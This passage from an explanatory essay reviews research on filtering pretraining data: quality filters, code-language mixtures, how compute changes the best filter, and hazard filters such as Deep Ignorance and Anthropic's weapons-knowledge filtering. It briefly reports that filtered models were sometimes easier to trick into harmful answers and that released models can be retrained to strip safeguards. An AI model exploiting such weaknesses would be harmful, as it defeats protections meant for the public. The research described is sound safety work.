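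An existing filter gives some idea of what such a loss might do. The AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how they then filtered it for educational value. Much as phi-1's developers did, they used a classifier to score each page, on a scale from 0 to 5 that focused on school-level material. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed 92% of the collection. Training a model on the remaining pages, called FineWeb-Edu, instead of FineWeb raised its MMLU score from 33% to 37% and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

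However, models trained on the filtered text did slightly worse on HellaSwag. With thresholds above 3, Hugging Face found further gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significant losses on HellaSwag and PIQA, which tests physical common sense, such as how to do household jobs. The comparison of thresholds used models with 1.82 billion parameters trained on only 8 billion tokens from a single web crawl, and Hugging Face warns that these might not be representative.

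Wettig and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own 1-billion-parameter models trained on 29 billion tokens. They also tried rebalancing the filtered text by setting a target for each combination of topic and format and taking the most educational pages within each. In effect, this lowered the standard for some kinds of pages and raised it for others.

| Test | Cleaned web text | Educational filter | Filter with rebalanced topics and formats |
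| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 30.3% | 34.3% | 34.2% |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 56.0% | 62.5% |
| PIQA | 71.3% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| Social IQa | 49.9% | 47.9% | 49.4% |
| Average of nine tests | 51.6% | 54.2% | 56.2% |

Rebalancing more than reversed the losses on HellaSwag and PIQA while barely lowering MMLU scores. The gain on HellaSwag is unsurprising because the researchers tuned the mixture for it, but they did not tune it for PIQA. On Social IQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions and the test in the table closest to user intent, training on the rebalanced mixture still produced slightly lower scores than training on the unfiltered text. This test didn't detect any benefit from hobby pages and tutorials for understanding people, though models this small may not be able to show much of one.

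The format of a page may matter as much as its subject. When Wettig and colleagues rebalanced only the formats of the unfiltered text, the HellaSwag score rose to 60.9%, but rebalancing only the topics lowered it to 56.2%. A third method, which grouped pages automatically and mostly by subject, raised the score to 59.4%, so subject probably matters somewhat. If tutorials help because they describe steps in a sensible order, a coding model could get some of the same benefit from programming tutorials.

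The quality filter in these experiments behaved much like a filter for topic and format. Wettig and colleagues measured how much of each topic and format the educational filter had kept, then chose pages at random in the same proportions. This alone gave 84% of the filter's average improvement. According to Penedo and colleagues, the filter cut back on business, finance and law, entertainment, and travel and property. A café owner's concerns about running the café would often fall under business.

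Penedo and colleagues also compared how well models trained on each collection predicted text from other sources. The model trained on the educational pages generally had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the text better, on Wikipedia, academic papers and programming languages. The one trained on FineWeb did better on Reddit, Twitter and the broad web. A filter can therefore make a model better at predicting code and worse at predicting how people write when they aren't being careful. Perplexity doesn't show whether the model misunderstood any of this text.

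### Variety of style and accidental lessons

A model can also learn things from web pages that the pages' subjects don't suggest. Google's PaLM model could translate between languages although its developers had not deliberately given it translation examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found more than 30 million translation pairs in PaLM's training data, across at least 44 languages. In small-scale experiments, removing this text made translation substantially worse, though the effect was weaker in larger models.

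A filter that sorts pages by subject has no category for such accidents. Something similar could happen with requests, as when a customer complains on a forum and a developer answers with a fix. The thread pairs a vague description with what the customer needed. Nobody seems to have counted these pairs or tested what happens without them. Many such pairs also appear in bug reports and programming forums, which a filter for a coding model could keep.

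A small, unplanned part of a corpus can matter a lot for one skill, as it does for translation. Experiments with mixtures of code and ordinary language show more broadly what each kind of text adds to the other.

#### How code affects language

Training on a moderate amount of code seems to improve a model's reasoning about ordinary text. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. The changes below are relative to the model trained without code.

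| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | Knowledge of the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.4% better | 3.4% worse |
| 75% | Benefit roughly maintained | 31% worse |
| 100% | 18.3% worse | 86% worse |

The knowledge tests consist of general factual questions, so a model that scores badly on them could still know how a shop works. But the model trained only on code had little text that could teach it general facts or how shops work. Reasoning held up well until code had replaced nearly all the other text, which suggests that a coding model could keep much of its reasoning ability with a fairly small share of ordinary language in its training data.

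Aryabumi and colleagues also compared models on 200 open-ended requests unrelated to code, with another model as the judge. A model trained on equal parts code and text beat one trained only on text, with wins exceeding losses by 6.6 percentage points. So a large share of code needn't make a model worse at answering ordinary requests. They didn't report this comparison for a model trained only on code, which would have been more informative about subject filtering.

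Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found a similar split using models with 374 million parameters. In one set of experiments, they kept the total amount of text fixed and replaced up to 90% of the ordinary language with code. In another, they kept all the language and added code until it made up half the text.

More code helped the models with arithmetic and with translating sentences into a formal notation, where they had to combine familiar words and structures in new ways. But it made them worse at turning active sentences into passive ones. When code replaced language, the trend line for this task fell by 42 percentage points between no code and all code, and the trend line for accuracy on general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, fell from about 25% to 16%.

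Some of the harm appeared even when the models were trained on as much ordinary language as before. That would suggest that code can interfere with language as well as displace it. On the sentence task, however, control models given extra language instead of code also got worse, though they still did better than the models trained on code. Longer training may explain part of the decline.

One of Petty and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring intent. The model has to decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no, such as when someone asks "But aren't you afraid?" and the reply is that sharks never attack anybody. Petty and colleagues list this among the tasks that code harms, but their figures hardly support that. Accuracy is about 51% to 52%, close to chance. It trends down by about 1 point when code replaces language and up by about half a point when they add code to the language.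 The models were too weak at the task for the mixture of code and language to make a visible difference.

#### How language affects code

Aryabumi and colleagues found that coding scores rose steadily with the share of code in the training data. The model trained only on code scored about 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code. Alibaba's code-only mixture also had the best coding scores in its comparison. These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary language teaches models general skills they need for programming, because removing all of it should then have lowered their coding scores.

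Petty and colleagues suggest that removing nearly all ordinary language from the training data could make a model worse at understanding prompts, and so less useful even for code. They didn't test this. Aryabumi and colleagues didn't see this effect on short problems with clear instructions, perhaps because the comments in source code teach enough English. A model trained this way could still misunderstand longer or less tidy requests.

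Writing by programmers partly substitutes for other text. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of a code-only corpus with GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks, reasoning in ordinary language improved by 6.3%, but coding scores fell by 9.4%. The coding tests were in Python, so they could not measure whether the discussions made the model better at understanding what programmers wanted.

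Training text can also influence the form of a model's answers. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that small models trained largely on code tend to produce well-formed tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. Braces, colons and quoted names are among the most common tokens in code but are rare in prose, so a model trained on 65% code gives them a high probability even in a neutral context. This is useful when the user wants a command, but it could be a drawback when the best reply to "show today's orders first" is a question in plain English.

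Later training may weaken such habits. After Petty and colleagues trained their models further on the formal notation, the models pretrained on more code were generally no better at balancing brackets than those pretrained on less.

### Which explanations concern intent

The explanations predict different results for a coding model that has lost its off-topic text.

| What the model lacks | Precise requests | Vague requests | Text that should help |
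| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of what users usually want | Little change | Worse | Text about the users' own situations |
| Everyday facts | Little change | Worse when the missing detail depends on such facts | Tutorials and pages about hobbies, homes and businesses |
| Simple skills that harder ones need | Worse on difficult tasks | Worse on difficult tasks | Text on any subject that exercises those skills |
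| Practice with varied writing | Worse if the wording is unusual | Worse if the wording is unusual | Informal writing, including programmers' own |

Only the first two explanations predict that a model would get worse specifically at inferring what users want, and they overlap, because a model needs facts about cafés to know what café owners usually want. A model that lacked simple skills would be weaker in general, unless those skills were mainly useful for understanding people. A model that had seen too little varied writing would misread prompts even when the user had stated every requirement, much as phi-1 has trouble with ungrammatical prompts.

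Models trained only on code score well on coding tests, which is evidence against the idea that programming depends on general skills from other text, at least for small models and short problems. These scores are compatible with the explanations based on goals and everyday facts, which predict little change on precisely stated problems. But the direct evidence for those explanations is also weak. Results on HellaSwag and PIQA suggest that filtering can remove everyday knowledge, while scores on the tests closest to intent either changed only slightly (on Social IQa) or were no better than random guessing.

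## Does the right amount of filtering change with scale?

The experiments on everyday knowledge mostly used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained on far less text than a commercial model. A filter that suits such a model may not suit a larger one. The best filter seems to depend on training compute, which researchers usually estimate like this:

compute (in FLOPs) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

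### Why a small budget favors a strict filter

A developer with a small budget can train on only a tiny part of the web, so there is little reason to keep mediocre pages when better ones are available. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a public competition between filters under these conditions. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the training method, so competitors could change only the text. The models had between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters. At every size, competitors could choose from about 57 times as many tokens as the model would train on, so a filter could discard 98% of the text and still leave enough for training.

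Strict filtering worked well here. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 on a set of 22 tests (0 is random guessing, 100 is perfect) when its training data had only basic cleaning, and 30.2 when a classifier also selected the best pages. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the competition's reference dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model trained on public data, with 40% less compute. Filters still help at this scale. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports gains on eight tests for Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens.

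Datasets that did well with the smallest models also tended to do well with models of 7 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.885). But the supply of text grew in step with the training budget, so strict filters always left enough text to train on. The right amount of filtering could still change with scale when the supply is fixed.

With a large training budget, a model may have to repeat filtered data many times. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered dataset, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens and would have to read the dataset more than five times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the benefit of repeating text falls off after about four passes. A looser filter would supply new text instead.

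Larger models may also be better at keeping useful text and noise apart. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple linear model that can learn at most r patterns. The data come from several tasks with inputs that don't overlap, and the lowest error the model can reach is

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

where each σ² measures how much one pattern matters, starting with the most important. Suppose 90% of the examples are ordinary text and 10% are code, with one equally strong pattern in each, so that the values of σ² are 0.9 and 0.1. A model with room for one pattern learns the ordinary text and nothing about code. A filter that removed the ordinary text would fix this. A model with room for two patterns learns both, and no longer needs the filter.

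In this example, ordinary text stops harming the model once the model is large enough, but it never helps because the two tasks have nothing in common. Off-topic text can help only through something the subjects share.

### How the best filter loosens with compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that a filter should depend on the training budget, using models that connect images with text. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) then measured the effect in language models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions, not test questions, from ten common benchmarks, and trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of the text, or on all of it.

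The top 3% was best with budgets around 10²⁰ FLOPs, the top 10% around 10²², and the top 30% from about 10²³. No text was repeated in these runs, so a shortage of filtered text can't explain the trend. Mizrahi and colleagues summarize it with a formula for the best percentage to keep, given a training compute of C:

best percentage ≈ 0.00004 × C^0.25

The formula gives 22% at 10²³ FLOPs and reaches 100%, meaning no filter, at about 4 × 10²⁵. But that is far more compute than was used in the runs the formula is based on, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the curve may bend as it approaches 100%. "No filter" here means no further filtering, because other developers had already cleaned this text, removed duplicates and had models rewrite some of it.

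The trend is also much weaker when a developer keeps the model small and trains it for longer, as companies often do to make models that are cheap to run. JetBrains' first Mellum, for example, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. This took about 10²³ FLOPs, but used 1,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Such a developer probably has more reason to filter strictly than the formula implies.

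Running out of filtered text may also matter less because models can train on the same text repeatedly. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, the more loosely filtered and ten times larger dataset from which it was selected. The strictly filtered text gave better results at several compute budgets, as long as the researchers increased weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and makes it less likely to memorize its training text. New text still worked better than repeated text. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.523 after ten passes and 0.550 when all of its DCLM-Baseline text was new. Fang and colleagues expect the looser text to give better results when compute is plentiful and data is the main limit.

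### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues studied that case. They wanted to know how well a model could do with a dataset D if compute were no object, which they write as

L\*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Here A is the training method, M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps, and ℓ is the loss of the finished model. In practice, the researchers trained models of many sizes for many different lengths of time and took the lowest loss. Training on all of Common Crawl was too expensive, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens and applied five filters to it.

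| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages that don't repeat themselves much | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognizes as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
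| DCLM-Baseline | The best of those pages, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

Mohri and colleagues conclude that, with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". Their models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and they measured average loss on three collections of cleaned, educational or model-written text. The smallest model did worse when trained on the whole sample than with the four looser filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained on the whole sample overtook those trained on any of the filtered versions, given enough steps, and larger models did so sooner.

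Mohri and colleagues also tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, in case it had done worse only because 14 million tokens were too few. The whole sample still did better.

The English filter is the closest of the five to a subject filter, because it removes pages for their language rather than their quality. About 72% of the sample failed it, yet including that text made large models better at predicting English. This is some evidence that text can help with a task it seems unrelated to. We can't tell from the experiment which rejected pages helped, and some may have contained English.

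Mohri and colleagues also added junk on purpose, either random strings such as "htb hqovl bwdws", drawn from 10,000 invented words, or additional web pages with their words in random order. Both made small models worse, but the harm shrank as the models grew. With 330 million parameters and about 11 billion training tokens, the models trained with shuffled pages did better than those without, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample. Mohri and colleagues expected that version to catch up too. Even a shuffled page contains "France" near "Paris", which may be enough to teach a model that the two are connected.

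Shuffled text did not help at the very start of a page, where a model can't yet tell whether the words will be in order. Mohri and colleagues consider this unimportant because most uses involve more than a few words. A one-line request gives a model less context than a long page, but they measured only loss, so it is unknown whether their models would misread short requests.

#### How much compute is enough?

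The amount of training needed before unfiltered text beats filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after roughly one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, it never overtook RefinedWeb with the largest pool.

Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the data. Both estimates came out near 10³⁰ FLOPs. By the formula for compute, the first would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend on the same small experiments, and the full pool is 24,000 times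 larger than the largest one they tested. They also made this projection only for RefinedWeb, and the compute needed to beat a stricter filter such as DCLM-Baseline could be different.

Current models use much less compute than the projected threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that these include models that advanced the frontier. The projected threshold is at least 10,000 times higher than the compute for these models and about 10 million times higher than the compute for Mellum. So the study gives developers no reason to stop filtering today, and Mohri and colleagues expect filters to remain important when compute is limited.

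### Higher scores, worse predictions

Researchers may disagree about filters partly because they measure different things. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, while the studies that favor strict filters relied mainly on benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues also found roughly the same trends on three benchmarks, including Social IQa, but with much more noise. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple, 2025) showed that a filter can improve either loss or benchmark results while worsening the other.

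In one study of classifiers like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, stricter filtering usually raised the scores of 350-million-parameter models on the science questions in ARC-Easy. But beyond a certain point, it also raised the models' loss on the collection of good text the classifier had learned from. With two of the collections, the strictest filters left models worse at predicting the good text than training on unfiltered pages did. Developers tend to assume that these classifiers select pages resembling the good text, but training on such pages should make a model better at predicting it.

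The classifier's formula explains why. An ideal classifier gives page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page in the good collection and on the web. Suppose a plainly worded question from a shop owner has probabilities of 0.010 and 0.020, in some convenient unit, and an encyclopedia-style explanation has 0.002 and 0.0002. The question is five times as common in the good collection, but it scores 0.33 and the explanation scores 0.91. A strict filter would discard the question because the web is full of similar ones.

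Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one good collection into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, models got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. Benchmark scores rose because the top tenth was also the most similar to the science questions. They conclude that quality filters are useful for removing bad text in bulk, and advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" set. For example, a filter for mathematical text lowered the ARC-Easy score when it was too strict, probably because the remaining pages were too specialized.

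Everyday requests are closer to common web text than to encyclopedia articles, so a strict quality filter might raise a model's benchmark scores while removing text that helps it understand those requests. This is only a guess, because the bottom tenth of a collection by quality may just be badly written.

Lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model either. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan says this is because reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, can improve a model a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. Neither Mohri and colleagues nor Mizrahi and colleagues put their models through post-training, so some of the differences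 they found might disappear or grow in a finished assistant.

### From quality filters to subject filters

In most of these studies, the filters remove spam and clumsy writing. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, filtered by subject instead. They extracted three sets of 8.4 billion tokens each, one on law, one on medicine and one on accounting, from 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages. They continued the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, either on one of these sets or on all the pages. Each model had the same amount of training, so the specialized ones were trained on their text seven times over.

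Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that specialized models predicted the answers to Brazilian professional exams better than general models at every size. They had expected specialization to matter less for larger models, which have more capacity to learn everything, but on the law exam the compute savings grew with size. The specialized model with 1.5 billion parameters reached its best result with 1.6 times less compute than the general one, and the model with 14 billion parameters reached its best with 4.3 times less. So a bigger model doesn't always need a looser filter, at least when the budget is small and the target is a single subject.

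The specialized models did worse on recent Portuguese exams in other subjects, which suggests that the filters had selected for subject and not just for better writing. However, the medical and accounting filters were loose because the web pages contained little on either subject. All of the models had also started with Qwen2.5's broad training. Exam questions, like most coding tests, also state everything the candidate needs.

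Mizrahi and colleagues came closer to a narrow model trained from scratch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the web pages most similar to one of ten benchmarks, or to all ten at once.

| Pages chosen for their similarity to | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.0% | 50.8% | 74.1% | 56.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 28.7% | 61.5% | 82.0% | 54.1% |
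| PIQA (household jobs) | 27.0% | 60.5% | 82.6% | 53.5% |
| All ten tests | 48.9% | 59.9% | 81.3% | 62.3% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the models trained for everyday situations and household jobs learned almost nothing that helps with exams. The model trained for exams lost 8 to 11 points on the two everyday tests. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected web pages similar to the code and text on GitHub, the average fell from 56.0% for unfiltered pages to 52.3%. Pages similar to StackExchange, a question-and-answer site that covers cooking and gardening as well as programming, gave 56.3%. These tests don't include programming, so we can't tell whether training on the GitHub-like pages improved coding enough to make up for the loss.

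Selecting text also improved results on some tests much more than on others. A model trained on pages matched to all ten tests needed about a tenth of the compute to do as well on ARC-Easy as a model trained on unfiltered text, but more than half the compute to do as well on WinoGrande, the test of pronoun-like gaps. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that knowledge of science is concentrated in certain pages, while the skill behind WinoGrande is spread across ordinary writing. If the ability to understand requests is spread out in the same way, a developer can't easily preserve it by keeping a few well-chosen pages.

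A second formula from Mohri and colleagues shows how a subject filter could harm a model's understanding of intent at any scale. It assumes a large, fully trained model that gives each answer the probability it has in similar training text. Let p be the share of that text that supports the right answer, c the share of this supporting text that the filter keeps, and w the share of the rest that it keeps. The filter then improves the model's prediction by

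−ln(p + (1 − p) × w / c)

This is positive only if the filter keeps a larger share of the right text than of the wrong text (w < c). When the café owner asks to "show today's orders first", she wants the oldest at the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the relevant text puts the oldest order first, mostly on pages about cafés, and 30% puts the newest first, mostly on pages about software. If a programming filter keeps 5% of the oldest-first text and 40% of the newest-first text, the formula gives −ln(0.7 + 0.3 × 8), or about −1.1, and the probability of the right reading falls from 70% to 23%.

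More compute wouldn't correct this, because the formula already assumes a model that has learned everything it can from the text. If the filter kept half of the text that puts the oldest order first, perhaps by including manuals and bug reports for café software, the probability would rise to about 74%, slightly higher than with no filter.

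## Can one subject be removed without harming the rest?

Researchers have tested hazard filters more carefully than filters that keep only programming, and found that removing one dangerous subject does little measurable harm to a model's other abilities. This is weak evidence about coding models, because their developers would remove nearly everything except one subject, including most of the everyday knowledge a café owner takes for granted.

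### Why the rest can survive

Much of what a model needs for ordinary requests appears in text on many subjects. People wait in line at cafés, clinics, airports and post offices, so a model can learn how queues work from text about any of them. But detailed facts about a drug appear mostly in medical text. The invented page counts below show how much text each filter might leave.

| What the pages teach | All subjects | Medicine removed | Only programming kept |
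| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People expect service in the order they arrived | 10,000 | 9,700 | 500 |
| What a particular drug does | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

If a model needs about 1,000 pages to learn about either the drug or the queue well, removing medical text leaves too few pages about the drug but enough about the queue. Keeping only programming text leaves too few about either.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a filter of the first kind on weapons-related biology. They wanted models that people could download without gaining this knowledge, since anyone with a copy can retrain it and undo most safeguards added after pretraining.

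The researchers used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the subject. Any document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The "strong" filter removed every suspect document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter differed only in the final stage, where a small classifier checked the suspect documents and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. Even when the classifier checked both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

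Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models went through their smaller corpora slightly more than once to reach that total.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons-related biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
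| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing gives 25% on the first two tests, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject when they couldn't compare the possible answers. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, perhaps partly because MMLU includes biology questions, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The gain on LAMBADA, in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, probably didn't come from filtering. The unfiltered model scored 51.9% in another comparison in the same paper, so scores on this test seem unstable.

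The blocklist was crude and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model after removing only the blocklisted documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be on the subject, which made up 0.94% of pretraining documents. By the classifier's standard, about eight in nine of the blocklisted documents were harmless, yet removing them barely changed the general scores.

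In a blog post about its *Deep Ignorance* project, EleutherAI concludes that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". This seems right for a filter meant to keep a model ignorant of one subject. A dangerous page that gets through may teach the model what its developers wanted to keep out, while other pages can usually make up for a harmless page that the filter removes. Overfiltering is a bigger concern for the developer of a coding model, because few of the remaining pages may cover what a removed page about café tills would have taught.

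### What a 33% reduction means

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, with one model in each pair trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

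On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction, because it counts only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Without subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the reduction would be only 9%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 41%.

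At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on MMLU as a whole, on its chemistry and biology questions, or on prose, code or mathematics. The mathematics scores were noisier than the others, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. Overly strict filtering most harmed performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the one removed.

For prose and code, "no significant drop" refers to perplexity. The researchers' score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a rise from 4.00 to 4.04 would give 0.99. A score near 1 means the filtered model predicts existing code about as well as before. It doesn't measure whether the model writes working programs or understands what a user wants.

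Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on a test but filter poorly. They compared several classifiers on generated harmful and harmless documents, and the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model following written rules. But when they added it as a second check after the small model, the combined filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents. A developer who wants to keep only programming text could have the same problem.

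### Removing words instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents, but a page about running a hospital may contain one paragraph on drugs and ten on staffing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages.

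To label tokens, they first used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, such as one that responds to mentions of medical research. Tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features counted as medical. The label could then spread to neighboring tokens, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the entire corpus. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software.

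They tested two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In the first, the model still reads them but doesn't learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

Medical language was scattered widely. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and in about another 40%, medical tokens made up no more than a tenth of the text. A filter that removes whole documents has to keep most of those lightly medical documents or throw away a lot of harmless text. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Rathi and Radford compared filters of varying strictness on models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed the models' ability in biology less than removing documents did.

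#### The 7,000-fold slowdown

The paper's best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model. Rathi and Radford calculate it in three steps:

1. They train a model on filtered text with an amount of compute C and measure its loss on medical text.
2. From a series of unfiltered models, they estimate C′, the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.
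3. They divide C by C′.

The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. With both methods, the gap grew with model size.

Training tokens in these experiments rose in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A model trained with a 7,000th of the compute would therefore be about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the exact 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend below that size. The figure also doesn't mean that teaching the model medicine again would take 7,000 times as much training.

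The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Removing tokens slightly lowered their scores on biology questions but did not visibly change their scores in other sciences or the humanities.

#### Later training to refuse

Some researchers had worried that a model would be harder to control on a subject it had never learned. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had seen placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

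Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily learn to refuse questions containing words it has hardly seen, even without understanding those words. Consistent with this, small models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text but were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A coding model might similarly learn to recognize that a request is about an unfamiliar business without being able to tell which details matter.

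Filters for toxic language have had less consistent results. O'Brien and colleagues describe experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They speculate that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. The ability to work out what people mean is probably more like these tendencies, since nearly any text in which people ask for things could help teach it. If so, removing one subject should barely affect it, though removing almost every subject could still do serious damage.

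### Where does a subject end?

Even medicine has no obvious boundary. Rathi and Radford defined it mainly by the topics in the exams they planned to use as tests. They counted human physiology, neurology and the pharmaceutical industry as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or healthcare policy. This is reasonable for their experiment, but software for a maternity clinic would need text about both physiology and pregnancy.

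Removing one subject can also harm others. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents from FineWeb-Edu until they had cut a fifth of the tokens. They then measured the loss on correct answers to exam questions, where a higher loss means that the model assigned the right answer a lower probability. The figures show the increase in loss over an unfiltered model of the same size.

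| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

The filtered models were hardly worse at other subjects, but their decline in biology was between a quarter and a third as large as their decline in medicine. They also became slightly better at predicting the kind of text that remained, presumably because they spent more of their training on it. A filter that keeps only programming would bring the same kind of improvement, but it would also remove nearly every other subject, so the models could lose far more.

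Because classifiers make errors, a filter can't precisely separate the target subject from everything else. O'Brien and colleagues report that articles about the economic and social effects of COVID-19 were a common source of mistakes. Their examples of errors include a report on oil prices, an encyclopedia entry for a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled .NET code from reverse engineering. Most of the documents that the filter removed from StackExchange were probably unrelated to the target subject.

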